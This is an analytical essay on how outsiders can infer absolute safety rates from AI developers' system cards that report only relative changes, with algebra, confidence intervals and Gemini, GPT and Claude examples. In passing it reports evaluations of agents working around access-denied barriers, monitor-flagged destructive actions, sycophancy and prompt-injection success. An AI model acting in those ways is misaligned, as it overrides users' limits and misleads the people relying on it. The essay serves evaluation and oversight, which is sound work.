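# What outsiders can verify from industry safety research that withholds absolute metrics

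## What a relative safety figure reports and what it leaves out

AI developers test new models for unsafe behaviour and publish some of the results, usually in documents called system cards or model cards. Many of these results are comparisons. A developer reports how much less often the new model misbehaves than the old one, but not how often either one does. Researchers, customers and regulators outside the company then have to work out what they can conclude from the comparison.

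Suppose a developer announces that harmful responses fell by 80%. The share of test questions answered harmfully could have fallen from 50% to 10%, or from 0.05% to 0.01%. Readers can't tell from the announcement whether the new model fails on one test question in ten or one in ten thousand.

The announcement omits the *level*, the absolute value of a safety measure, such as 5 failures per 100 test prompts. The old model is the *baseline*, the model, system or earlier period against which the developer reports a change. The measure is a *violation rate*, the share of test responses that break the developer's safety policy. It depends on the model, the *prompt set* (the collection of test inputs) and the *grader* (the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a failure).

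A level always depends on the prompt set and the grader, and changing either can move it a long way. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main content-safety tests use conversations that OpenAI chose because its existing models handled them badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI checked the program that graded factual accuracy against human judges, and the two agreed 75% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the program tended to catch more real errors than the people did, which suggests that human grading is not a fully reliable standard either.

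### Three ways to leave the level out

A *relative reduction* is the fall in a rate divided by the baseline rate. A *percentage-point difference* is one rate minus the other. A *threshold claim* is a statement that a model passed or stayed below a limit, which the developer may or may not disclose. A fall from 5% to 1% could be reported in any of these forms, and each is consistent with a different set of actual rates.

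| What the developer reports | Rates that would fit |
|---|---|
| "The violation rate fell by 80%" | 50% to 10%, 5% to 1%, 0.05% to 0.01% |
| "The violation rate fell by 4 percentage points" | 50% to 46%, 5% to 1%, 4.01% to 0.01% |
| "The model met our launch threshold" (limit undisclosed) | Any rate on the right side of a limit that outsiders do not know |

OpenAI has reported relative reductions in sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering users or agreeing with them whatever the merits. In early trials on live traffic, OpenAI found that sycophancy was less prevalent with GPT-5's main chat model than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. It gave no prevalence for either model. It did give scores on a fixed prompt set, where GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the new model 0.052, a relative reduction of 64%. But OpenAI built that set from messages that could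 elicit a bad response, so the 0.145 is weak evidence of how often GPT-4o flattered people in ordinary use.

Google's model cards usually report safety results as percentage-point differences between models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that multilingual safety worsened by 5.4 points but doesn't give the rate for either model. It also states that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds" for child safety, without giving the thresholds.

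A threshold claim involves two numbers, the limit and the level, and a developer can withhold either. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a limit but not the level when it said that AI had made its own research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Research speed matters for safety because faster AI development leaves less time for oversight. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version of Anthropic's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. A reader who knew only that the speed-up was less than 2 could not have told whether it was 1.97 or 1.3.

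A safety report can also give an absolute score but omit the threshold needed to interpret it. An earlier online critique, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, points to OpenAI's conclusion that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that its Deep Research agent had solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises, but did not say which score would have counted as dangerous. Without that threshold, the 70% neither supports nor refutes the conclusion.

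Even an honest choice between relative and percentage-point figures can change which improvement looks larger. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each generate that turn using simulated tools. A monitoring program graded the results for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

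Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above (0.135% of tasks) and Astra received 34 (0.063%). Flags at severity 1 or 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. The severe flags fell more in relative terms (53% against 30%), but the mild ones fell about eighty times as much in percentage points (5.84 against 0.07). Both descriptions are correct, so a developer can emphasize either result by choosing which one to report. Readers can calculate both here because OpenAI published the rates in the full card. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, gives the result only as "roughly half as many flags".

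### Which questions need a level

Whether a missing absolute level matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A relative reduction or a percentage-point difference is enough to show whether a measure improved, provided that both models were tested on the same prompts with the same grader and that the change is too large to be chance. An engineer choosing between two training methods may not need to know more than that.

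A relative figure cannot show how often a system fails, and an absolute rate shows this only for the conditions tested. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model doing office work ran into a barrier such as an access-denied error, and the grader recorded whether it looked for a way around it. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These absolute rates are high, but every run began just after the model had hit a barrier, most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI's other safeguards were switched off. To estimate a rate for ordinary work, an outsider would also need to know how often such barriers come up and how often the safeguards would intervene.

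Harm in use brings in a further quantity, because the number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the volume of use. At Astra's rate for severe flags, a million tasks would yield

0.00063 × 1,000,000 = 630 flags.

At Sol's rate, the same million tasks would yield about 1,350 severe flags. If users gave Astra three million tasks, the total would be about 1,890, more than Sol's, even though Astra's rate is 53% lower. These volumes are invented, and OpenAI regards the simulation mainly as evidence about its own internal use. A reader who knew only the 53% figure could work out that severe flags would increase if use grew by a factor of more than about 2.1, but not whether the total was 630 or 63,000. Estimating harm from the total would also require judging how many flags were correct and how much damage each action did.

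Judging whether the risk is acceptable takes the most information. It requires the absolute level of risk, an estimate of harm, and a standard to compare them against, and people who agree on every number can still disagree about the standard. There is a serious case for doing without absolute levels. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the absolute risk of catastrophe from a model is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little data. It adds that relative risk can allow meaningful comparisons even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. A company might then ask whether its release adds to the danger that rival models already pose.

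That argument is good for engineered pandemics, because nobody has a reliable figure for how often they occur, but it is poor for violation rates. A developer that reports an 80% fall in its violation rate normally knew both rates when it calculated the fall. A purely relative standard is also weak because every company can be no worse than its competitors while all of them are unacceptably bad.

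### Why developers withhold levels

Developers rarely explain why a particular rate is missing from a table, but they sometimes explain *redaction*, the removal of information from the public version of a document that a reviewer or regulator may see in full. Those explanations are the best documentary evidence of why developers withhold rates, but most of them concern text in general, so applying them to failure rates is an inference.

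Two reasons for withholding safety information are clearly documented: it could help attackers, and it could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) gives both. Anthropic removed text that it expected to "directly increase misuse-related risk" and text whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. Anthropic had used nearly the same wording in a 2025 pilot report. It also cited the risk of speeding up other developers when it redacted much of the evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

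Commercial secrecy is a much better reason for withholding some measures than others. A rival could learn a good deal from how fast a company's research is accelerating, but very little from the share of hateful replies on a prompt set it has never seen. The worry about attackers is plausible where they could use a failure rate to work out which defence is weakest or whether another hundred attempts are worth the trouble. But a company can publish such a rate without revealing how the defence works, and OpenAI has published some. It left some of GPT-5's defences against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails that a model reads) undescribed because attackers adapt. For Astra, however, it reported that injection attacks on one benchmark succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

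Neither reason rules out a confidential reviewer, since Anthropic has already used one. It showed METR all the text it had redacted from the 2025 report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. It also gave METR an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report (METR, 2026).

Concern about leaked tests is a third possible reason for withholding absolute figures, though this one is inferred. If test questions get into a model's training data, the model can score well because it has seen the answers, a problem known as contamination. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes the problem and observes that leading developers commonly rely on internal, non-public testing. Contamination is a sound reason to keep the prompts private but hardly a reason to withhold the score, because a figure such as 5% doesn't reveal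 the questions or answers. OpenAI published its rates on the 54,218 Codex tasks without releasing the tasks. A reviewer who agreed not to share the prompts could see them too.

Developers might also fear misleading comparisons between companies. A company that tests its model on hard prompts may report a 10% failure rate while a competitor with laxer tests reports 1%, and a newspaper may rank the first company as less safe. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so even its own scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones. This worry may lead some developers to withhold absolute figures, but that is an inference, and OpenAI chose to publish its scores with a warning. The worry doesn't justify refusing a confidential reviewer, who can read the prompts and grading instructions and see why the numbers differ.

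A company may also withhold an absolute rate to avoid embarrassment, since "down 80%" makes a better announcement than "now 10%". No developer cites this motive, so it too is an inference, and a tentative one given that OpenAI did publish the 64% for Sol. Embarrassment is the motive least compatible with outside review, because a reviewer's published conclusion could do nearly as much damage as the number, even if the number stayed secret. If a company won't show a rate to anyone under any terms, concerns about methods, attackers and test questions explain the refusal less well than they explained the missing table entry. Embarrassment then becomes more likely, but the company may instead be put off by the cost of a review, doubt that a reviewer can keep a secret, or never have measured the rate.

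## Working out what the published numbers imply

A violation rate must lie between 0% and 100% both before and after any published change. When a paper reports the change but withholds the rate, simple algebra can often rule out part of that range and occasionally recover the rate itself.

### The algebra of bounds

Call the baseline's violation rate p₀ and the new model's p₁. If a developer reports a relative reduction r, then

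p₁ = (1 − r) × p₀.

Since the old rate p₀ is at most 100%, the new rate p₁ is at most 1 − r. After an 80% reduction, the new model fails on at most 20% of the test prompts. There is no lower bound above zero, because p₀ could be 0.05% or smaller. The upper bound is usually too loose to be very useful. For example, OpenAI's 69% fall in sycophancy among free users implies a prevalence of at most 31% for GPT-5, and few people would have guessed higher than that. The upper bound is informative only when the reduction is very large. After a 99% fall, the new rate is at most 1%.

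A percentage-point difference gives a floor instead. If the rate fell by d points, the baseline must have been at least d, because the new rate can't be negative. If it rose by d points, the new rate must be at least d. (There are ceilings too, but a 4-point change only rules out rates above 96% for the better model, so they hardly matter.)

The minimum therefore applies to the failure rate of whichever model did worse. When a developer announces an improvement in percentage points, outsiders learn something about the old model's failure rate but almost nothing about the new one's. A small change reveals little about either, because a failure rate that stays at 40% and one that stays at 0.4% both produce a change of zero.

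A reader who has both figures can recover the levels. The fall in points is the relative reduction multiplied by the baseline, so

p₀ = d / r and p₁ = p₀ − d.

If the relative reduction is r = 80% and the absolute reduction is d = 4 percentage points, the baseline rate is 4 / 0.8 = 5% and the new rate is 1%. A developer that gives the relative reduction in a blog post and the absolute reduction in a table has therefore disclosed both rates, perhaps unintentionally.

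Rounding makes the estimate less precise. If the developer rounded both of those figures to whole numbers, the baseline could be anywhere from about 4.3% to 5.7%, which is still a good estimate. For OpenAI's severe flags for GPT-6 Astra, dividing the rounded fall of 0.07 points by the rounded reduction of 53% gives a baseline of 0.132%, close to the actual figure of 0.135%. The method is unreliable when the relative change is small, because the rounding error is then large compared with the number the reader is dividing by. For example, if a fall is reported as both "1 point" and "2%", the baseline could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

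Both figures also have to come from the same test. OpenAI's 69% came from live traffic, while its fixed prompt set showed a fall of 9.3 points. Dividing 9.3 points by 69% gives 13.5%, which looks like a plausible rate but applies to neither the traffic nor the prompt set.

### How to read Google's safety tables

These rules apply to Google's model cards, which have given point differences without levels since at least Gemini 2.5 Flash in spring 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that the model's violation rate was higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 8.7 points on text prompts, 12.9 on image prompts and 1.55 on multilingual ones. By the rule for rises, 2.5 Flash broke Google's policies on at least 8.7% of the text prompts and 12.9% of the image prompts, as judged by an automated grader.

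Those policies cover child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, dangerous instructions, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. A single rate combines them all. When Google's staff reviewed the flagged responses from 2.5 Flash, they found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". The real violations were mostly sexually suggestive or hateful passages that users had asked for, often in creative writing such as historical fiction. The 8.7% figure is therefore a floor on the share of responses that the grader flagged, and the share that a person would call violations may be much lower.

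The same card also gives figures for an April preview of 2.5 Flash, which had violation rates 4.1 points higher than 2.0 Flash on text and 9.6 points higher on images. Subtracting the preview's text figure from the final version's suggests that text violations rose another 4.6 points between the two. This holds only if Google ran both versions on the same tests. The preview figures had been public since April, so Google may have copied them instead of rerunning the preview on revised tests.

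Point differences are easy to misread as relative changes. *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, describes the preview as producing "4.1% more unsafe text" than its predecessor. Taken literally, that would be a rise from, say, 5% to 5.2%. A rise of 4.1 percentage points would take 5% to 9.1%, which is 82% more. The misreading always makes a change look smaller, because the relative change is the point difference divided by the starting rate, which is below 100%.

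Google's notation makes the mistake easy. Its cards describe the scores as "an absolute percentage increase or decrease in performance", and until mid-2026 the tables used a plain percent sign. "Absolute percentage" presumably means percentage points. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives −10.4% for text safety compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that means points, 2.5 Pro failed on at least 10.4% of the prompts. If it is a relative change, there is no such minimum, and the failure rate might have fallen from 1% to about 0.9%.

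Later cards make the first reading much more likely. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (Google DeepMind, July 2026) heads the column "percentage point increase/decrease", though the cells still have percent signs. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Google DeepMind, August 2026) replaces most of those signs with "pp". Both cards keep the old "absolute percentage" sentence, which is good evidence that Google meant percentage points all along.

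The plus and minus signs are more confusing than the units. A minus sign on a violation rate means the model got better, but a reader told that the score shows an increase or decrease "in performance" would expect it to mean the model got worse. Google DeepMind explained this for 2.5 Flash. By the time of the Gemini 3 Pro card that November, it had dropped the explanation for the safety rows, and readers had to rely on colour, with green for improvements and red for regressions.

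Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) shows how easily published changes can be misread. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro, text safety changed by +0.10%, multilingual safety by +0.11% and image safety by −0.33%, and Google concluded that the new model outperformed the old one on safety. The two increases are almost certainly regressions, because Google marked both "non-egregious", a label that makes sense only for additional violations. Anyone reading a black-and-white printout would probably take them for improvements. If they are regressions, Google's conclusion rests on the fall in the image figure outweighing the two smaller rises, for an average improvement of 0.04 points.

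Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May 2026) gives the colours as blue and orange in the main text but as green and yellow in a footnote. The 3.6 Flash card in July added "Lower is better" to the safety rows, and the August and September cards kept it. In those last two cards, the footnote on tone (how the model words its answers on sensitive topics) still gives Gemini 3 Flash as the baseline, although the column heading gives the immediate predecessor.

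The 3.8 Flash card of September 2026 is the latest clear example of a card whose table gives differences but no absolute levels. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon updated on 13 October 2026, but it is unclear whether that card does the same. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) doesn't resolve this, because its misuse chapters cover weapons, hacking and manipulation rather than the everyday content policies the tables are based on.

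### What the Gemini Flash figures imply

In the four Flash cards from May to September 2026, each new model is the baseline for the next. The changes below are in percentage points, and lower is better. Each floor is based only on the figure beside it, on the assumption that the score is a violation rate.

| New model and baseline | Text safety | Floor from text | Multilingual safety | Floor from multilingual |
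|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash vs. 3 Flash | −3.9 | 3 Flash: 3.9% | −2.6 | 3 Flash: 2.6% |
| 3.6 Flash vs. 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | 3.5 Flash: 1.35% | −5.45 | 3.5 Flash: 5.45% |
| 3.7 Flash vs. 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | 3.7 Flash: 1.17% | −0.48 | 3.6 Flash: 0.48% |
| 3.8 Flash vs. 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | 3.7 Flash: 0.4% | +5.4 | 3.8 Flash: 5.4% |

The assumption is safe, though Google no longer states it. The 2.5 Flash model card defined the scores as changes in violation rates, and Google has described the text and multilingual tests in the same words ever since.

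The last entry is the most useful. It shows that Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on at least 5.4% of the prompts in Google's multilingual test, or more than one in 19. The true rate could be close to that minimum, such as 6%, or as high as 60%.

Google DeepMind wrote that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly". Whether a 5.4-point rise is slight depends on 3.7 Flash's failure rate, which the card omits. If 3.7 Flash failed on 5% of the prompts, the rate more than doubled, and if it failed on 1%, the rate rose more than sixfold. The relative rise is under 10% only if 3.7 Flash was already failing on more than 54% of the prompts.

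Google may have meant "slightly" to describe severity. The card reports that manual review found the losses to be overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. That finding could justify the word, but Google has used the same sentence in every card in the series, so it is hard to tell how closely it describes these particular failures. The sentence also groups false positives with mild violations. If most of the additional flags were false positives, the model may hardly have changed, whereas if most were real but mild violations, it got worse by nearly the full 5.4 points.

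Google's wording doesn't match the size of the changes it describes. In February, Google DeepMind used "outperform" for 3.1 Pro when the changes were a third of a point or less. In July, it said that 3.6 Flash outperformed its predecessor when the multilingual rate fell by 5.45 points. Two months later, it described a rise of almost exactly the same size as slight. Readers should take the direction and size of a change from the table and ignore the summary above it.

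The row for unjustified refusals, which tracks how often a model turns down borderline but acceptable requests, raises a similar problem. Google's summaries in all four cards describe these refusals as low but give only differences, all of them increases: +0.8, +0.25, +0.84 and +1.1 points. These figures imply only that 3.8 Flash refuses at least 1.1% of such requests, and they don't show that its rate is low. An earlier comparison, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), gives a better idea of the scale. Refusals fell by 10.4 points from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the older model had refused at least 10.4% of the borderline prompts.

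### Why the changes can't be added together

Suppose the four multilingual changes can be joined into one chain, with 3 Flash starting at a rate of m. Then 3.5 Flash would be at m − 2.6, 3.6 Flash at m − 8.05, 3.7 Flash at m − 8.53 and 3.8 Flash at m − 3.13. Because no rate can be negative, m would have to be at least 8.53%, far above the 2.6% minimum that 3 Flash's own comparison supports. The chain would also mean that 3.8 Flash reversed nearly two-thirds of the improvement made by the three models before it.

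The chain implies that 3.8 Flash's own rate is at least 8.53 − 3.13 = 5.4%, but the September card already implies this.

Google's warnings rule out chaining together the changes reported in successive cards. Every card in the series says that Google computed the results with improved evaluations and that they are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards. Google says it refines the graders to reduce errors and updates the prompts. A chain works only if each model in the middle has the same rate in both cards where it appears. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for instance, is the new model in July and the baseline in August. If Google made the prompts harder in between, the same model could have scored 3% in July and 9% in August, and neither card would show it.

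The error is easy to write down. For each model in the middle, let a be its rate on the test used when it was new, and b its rate on the test used when it became the baseline. Then

sum of the four changes = (3.8 Flash's rate in September − 3 Flash's rate in May) + (a − b) for each of 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash.

The sum equals the real change only if the three (a − b) terms add up to zero, and Google publishes neither a nor b. The invented rates below fit every published multilingual figure, but in them 3 Flash starts at 2.6%, not 8.53%.

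| Card | Baseline's rate | New model's rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3 Flash: 2.6% | 3.5 Flash: 0% | −2.6 |
| July | 3.5 Flash: 5.45% | 3.6 Flash: 0% | −5.45 |
| August | 3.6 Flash: 0.48% | 3.7 Flash: 0% | −0.48 |
| September | 3.7 Flash: 0% | 3.8 Flash: 5.4% | +5.4 |

These rates are unrealistic, and it is not credible that a new prompt set moved 3.5 Flash from 0% to 5.45%. The example shows only that the published figures don't rule it out.

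The warning may be boilerplate. Google's index dates the last three cards 21 July, 13 August and 2 September, which left about three weeks between releases to revise the tests. The warning also refers to results "reported below", although the table in these cards is above it. That phrase fitted the layout of the 2.5 Flash card in 2025, so Google has probably been copying the paragraph from card to card. Some of the tests may not have changed, but an outsider can't tell which, so 8.53% is a conjecture about 3 Flash and shouldn't be quoted as a finding.

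The same reasoning applies to text safety. If the changes of −3.9, −1.35, +1.17 and −0.4 are added together, 3 Flash would be at 5.25% or more and 3.8 Flash at 0.77% or more. Taken separately, the changes give a minimum of 3.9% for 3 Flash and none for 3.8 Flash, because 3.8 Flash's text score improved.

The text chain can be extended back to 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 8.7 points worse than 2.0 Flash, 3 Flash was 3.1 points better than 2.5 Flash, and the four later changes bring the total to +1.12. A positive total implies that Google's September 2026 model breaks its text policies more often than 2.0 Flash did. The model may do so, but the total is poor evidence of it. Google said that the 8.7-point rise was largely false positives or mild material, and that it has been refining the grader to reduce false positives ever since. If a better grader stopped flagging harmless fiction, the measured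 rates of all the models would drop. That drop would not appear in any card, because each card compares two models rather than two graders, so the old false positives would remain in the chain's total.

### The child-safety thresholds

Google gives neither a level nor a difference for child safety. The sentence about launch thresholds in the 3.8 Flash card appears, with only the model names changed, in all seven of these cards from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 onwards. It is missing from the June 2025 card for 2.5 Flash, where Google DeepMind reported only that the model performed similarly to 2.0 Flash on its content policies, including child safety.

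Without the limits, readers can't derive a numerical bound from the claim. Google puts the claim under human red teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to provoke bad responses. The limit could therefore be a count rather than a rate, such as no severe response in a given number of attempts. The plural "thresholds" suggests there are several limits.

It is also unclear what the thresholds protect children from. Google's policy list includes child sexual abuse material and exploitation, which matter whatever the user's age. But according to the OECD summary, Google was planning in April 2025 to open Gemini to children under 13, and keeping unsuitable material away from young users would need different tests. The cards mention only protecting "children online", which could refer to either aim.

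If true, the claim still means that Google has set limits for child safety, tested each model against them and found the result acceptable. A regulator or a former employee could contradict a false claim, which gives Google a reason to be careful.

Seven passes in a row are only weak evidence that the thresholds are strict, though. Google publishes a card when it releases a model, and it presumably wouldn't release a model that missed a required threshold, so every card would show a pass whether the thresholds were strict or lenient. To judge how strict they are, an outsider would need to know the thresholds themselves, or how many models Google had delayed or retrained for missing them.

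The passes also don't show a trend. Google may have tightened or loosened the thresholds between cards, and two models can both pass while one is far worse than the other. Google also reports in the cards that human testers found "similar or improved" safety compared with the previous model, on child safety and the other content policies together. Without a number, "similar" could cover a small regression each time, and several small regressions can add up to a large one. A fixed threshold would eventually stop that drift, but Google doesn't say whether its thresholds are fixed. The 3.8 Flash card includes both the phrase "similar or improved" and the 5.4-point multilingual rise. These don't contradict each other, because the first describes human testing and the second an automated test, but they show that a model can be "similar or improved" in one kind of test and considerably worse in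 another.

Disclosing the limit would help considerably, even if Google still withheld the rate. If the limit were 1% and Google reported a rise of 0.4 points, the new model's rate would have to be between 0.4% and 1%, and its predecessor's 0.6% or below. Google has not explained why it withholds the limits. One possible reason is that any limit above zero would be hard to defend in public when the subject is child abuse.

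## Checking whether the comparison is fair

Bounds calculated from a published change hold only if that change is sound. A developer can report two accurate rates and still mislead readers by picking a weak baseline, testing too few prompts or revising the test between models. Outsiders can check for most of these problems without knowing the missing rates.

### The choice of baseline

Suppose a new chatbot breaks its developer's policies on 2% of test prompts. The same model without its safety filters breaks them on 10%, and last year's chatbot, with filters, broke them on 1%. The developer could truthfully announce that the filters cut violations by 80%, or that violations have doubled in a year.

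| Baseline | What a lower rate shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The company's previous model | The new model does better on this test than the one it replaces | The previous model may have been unusually bad |
| A competitor's model | The company is no worse than a rival | Both may be unacceptable, or the company may have tested the rival poorly |
| The same model without safeguards | The safeguards work to some extent | Customers never had the unprotected model, so the product may not have become safer |
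| A world without modern AI | AI adds little danger in total | The people working without AI may have had poor tools or too little time |

The comparison fails if the developer doesn't name the baseline, or changes it between releases without explaining why. Unnamed baselines are common in reports on catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics. These reports usually give the *marginal risk*, which is the risk that a new model adds to a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they mean.

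The gap between the two baselines grows over time. If each new model raises the risk by 5% over the most dangerous model already on the market, every release looks nearly harmless against the post-AI baseline. After 15 such releases, the risk has more than doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), but only a comparison with the pre-AI baseline would show that increase.

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. GovAI found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.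 Anthropic allowed itself something similar, reasoning that it would add little to the risk, and promised to press the US government for regulation. Google issued a new framework in April 2026.

There are good reasons to measure relative risk. Absolute risk is hard to estimate, and *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty for AI systems that replace an existing process, because the true outcomes are often delayed, unknowable or too expensive to collect. European transport regulation has also long used a relative standard, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's model, a company's stricter safeguards may prevent very little harm.

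GovAI considers marginal risk generally sensible but doubts the version that compares a company's model with a competitor's. The company has to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, and the rival may keep both secret. Attackers may not have heard of the rival's model, may find it awkward to switch, or may get more from using both models together. The argument is weaker still for accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. Similarly, an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because more passengers had died on another airline's flights.

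A developer's marginal risk can also be small when the total risk is enormous. In *marginal risk is bs*, an online exchange, a critic argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply gives a counterexample in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The reply's arithmetic is right, but the example makes marginal risk look worse as a safety standard, since all three developers would pass a test based only on how much risk each one adds.

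### Test results carried over from another model

In 2026, Google used a comparison in place of a full set of tests for two of its models. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protections, and lower *alert thresholds* that give early warning. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google DeepMind relied on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not reached any critical level. It judged that Flash had no meaningful new capabilities in the relevant fields and was therefore unlikely to reach a critical level either. It reported additional testing only in hacking, where earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold.

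Google DeepMind repeated the argument for Gemini 3.6 Flash in July. The argument holds if the new model is no more capable than the tested one, which readers can partly check using the benchmark table in the same model card. Gemini 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on all ten performance results. AI research is one of the fields the framework covers, and on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% against 42.6%. On a set of long software tasks, it scored 49% against 12%. Yet Google described 3.1 Pro as its "most generally capable model".

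These scores don't refute Google's conclusion, because a model can improve a great deal at engineering exercises and still be far from automating research. The July table also omits two reasoning tests on which 3.1 Pro beat 3.5 Flash in May, so the older model may still have been ahead on those. But the gap on MLE-Bench is large enough that Google should have explained why it didn't count as a material increase.

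Google DeepMind tested the next model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, directly. It reported findings for each field and again found that the model reached no critical level. 3.7 Flash builds on 3.6 Flash and outscored it on most benchmarks, so Google was probably right about the earlier model too.

Direct testing also found that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, something the two earlier cards had not mentioned. Some expert testers obtained accurate, actionable information throughout both attack scenarios, although average scores were modest and some details came only with expert steering. Google measured the model's help against what people could find on the web, which is close to a pre-AI baseline. Outsiders can't tell whether Gemini 3.6 Flash, released about three weeks earlier, would have reached the same threshold.

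### Whether chance could explain the change

Two equally safe models will rarely produce exactly the same number of failures. Suppose a developer tests each model on 1,000 prompts, and failures fall from 10 to 2. That is an 80% reduction, but it rests on 12 failures in all. To find a 95% confidence interval, a statistician takes the ratio of the two rates (here 0.2) and calculates the standard error of its logarithm:

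√(1/2 − 1/1,000 + 1/10 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.77.

Multiplying and dividing 0.2 by e^(1.96 × 0.77) gives ratios from about 0.04 to 0.91, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 96%. If failures had fallen from 500 to 100, the reduction would still be 80%, but the interval would run only from about 76% to 84%. The width of the interval depends far more here on the number of failures than on the number of prompts, so a safe model needs a very large test because it produces few failures.

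Small changes in percentage points need large tests as well. The approximate number of independent prompts per model needed to detect a change of d from a rate of p is

n ≈ 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / d².

The 7.85 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, so the test would detect a real change of the given size four times in five. For a change of 0.1 percentage points from a rate of 1%, the formula gives about 155,000 prompts per model. Google reported a text-safety change of that size for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could easily be noise unless the test was very large. The 5.4-point multilingual rise for Gemini 3.8 Flash is much easier to establish, because about 1,350 prompts per model would be enough at any starting rate.

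A developer can often use fewer prompts by giving both models the same ones and comparing their answers in pairs. Suppose both models fail on 0.85% of prompts, only the old one fails on 0.15%, and only the new one fails on 0.05%. The old model's failure rate is 1% and the new one's is 0.9%, as before, but the models differ on only 0.2% of the prompts. Detecting the difference now takes about 15,700 prompts. This reduction depends on the two models failing on largely the same prompts, and it disappears if their failures are unrelated.

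Similar prompts cause the opposite problem. A developer might write 20 scenarios and reword each one 50 times to make 1,000 prompts. If a model's results within a scenario have a correlation of even 0.1, those 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 170 independent ones.

If a relative reduction is published without the number of prompts or failures, readers can't calculate a confidence interval to check whether it could be due to chance. The Flash cards for May, July and August give neither number. Google writes that it expects variation in its automated results and that its staff review flagged responses for this reason. That review can show whether individual flags were serious, but not whether the difference between two models is larger than chance would produce.

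### Errors by the grader

A grader can miss real failures and flag safe responses. If p is the true failure rate, c the share of failures that the grader catches and w the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = c × p + w × (1 − p).

If a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, and true failures fall from 2% to 0.4%, the measured rate falls from 3.76% (1.8% + 1.96%) to 2.35% (0.36% + 1.99%). The developer would then report a 37% reduction when the true reduction is 80%. False alarms hardly change as the model improves, so they make up a growing share of the flags, reaching about 85% for the new model.

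The grader's errors distort the percentage-point difference much less, because false alarms that affect both models equally mostly cancel out. The grader measures a true fall of 1.6 points as 1.41. An outsider who suspects a noisy grader should therefore trust a point difference more than a relative reduction, as long as the grader makes the same kinds of error on both models.

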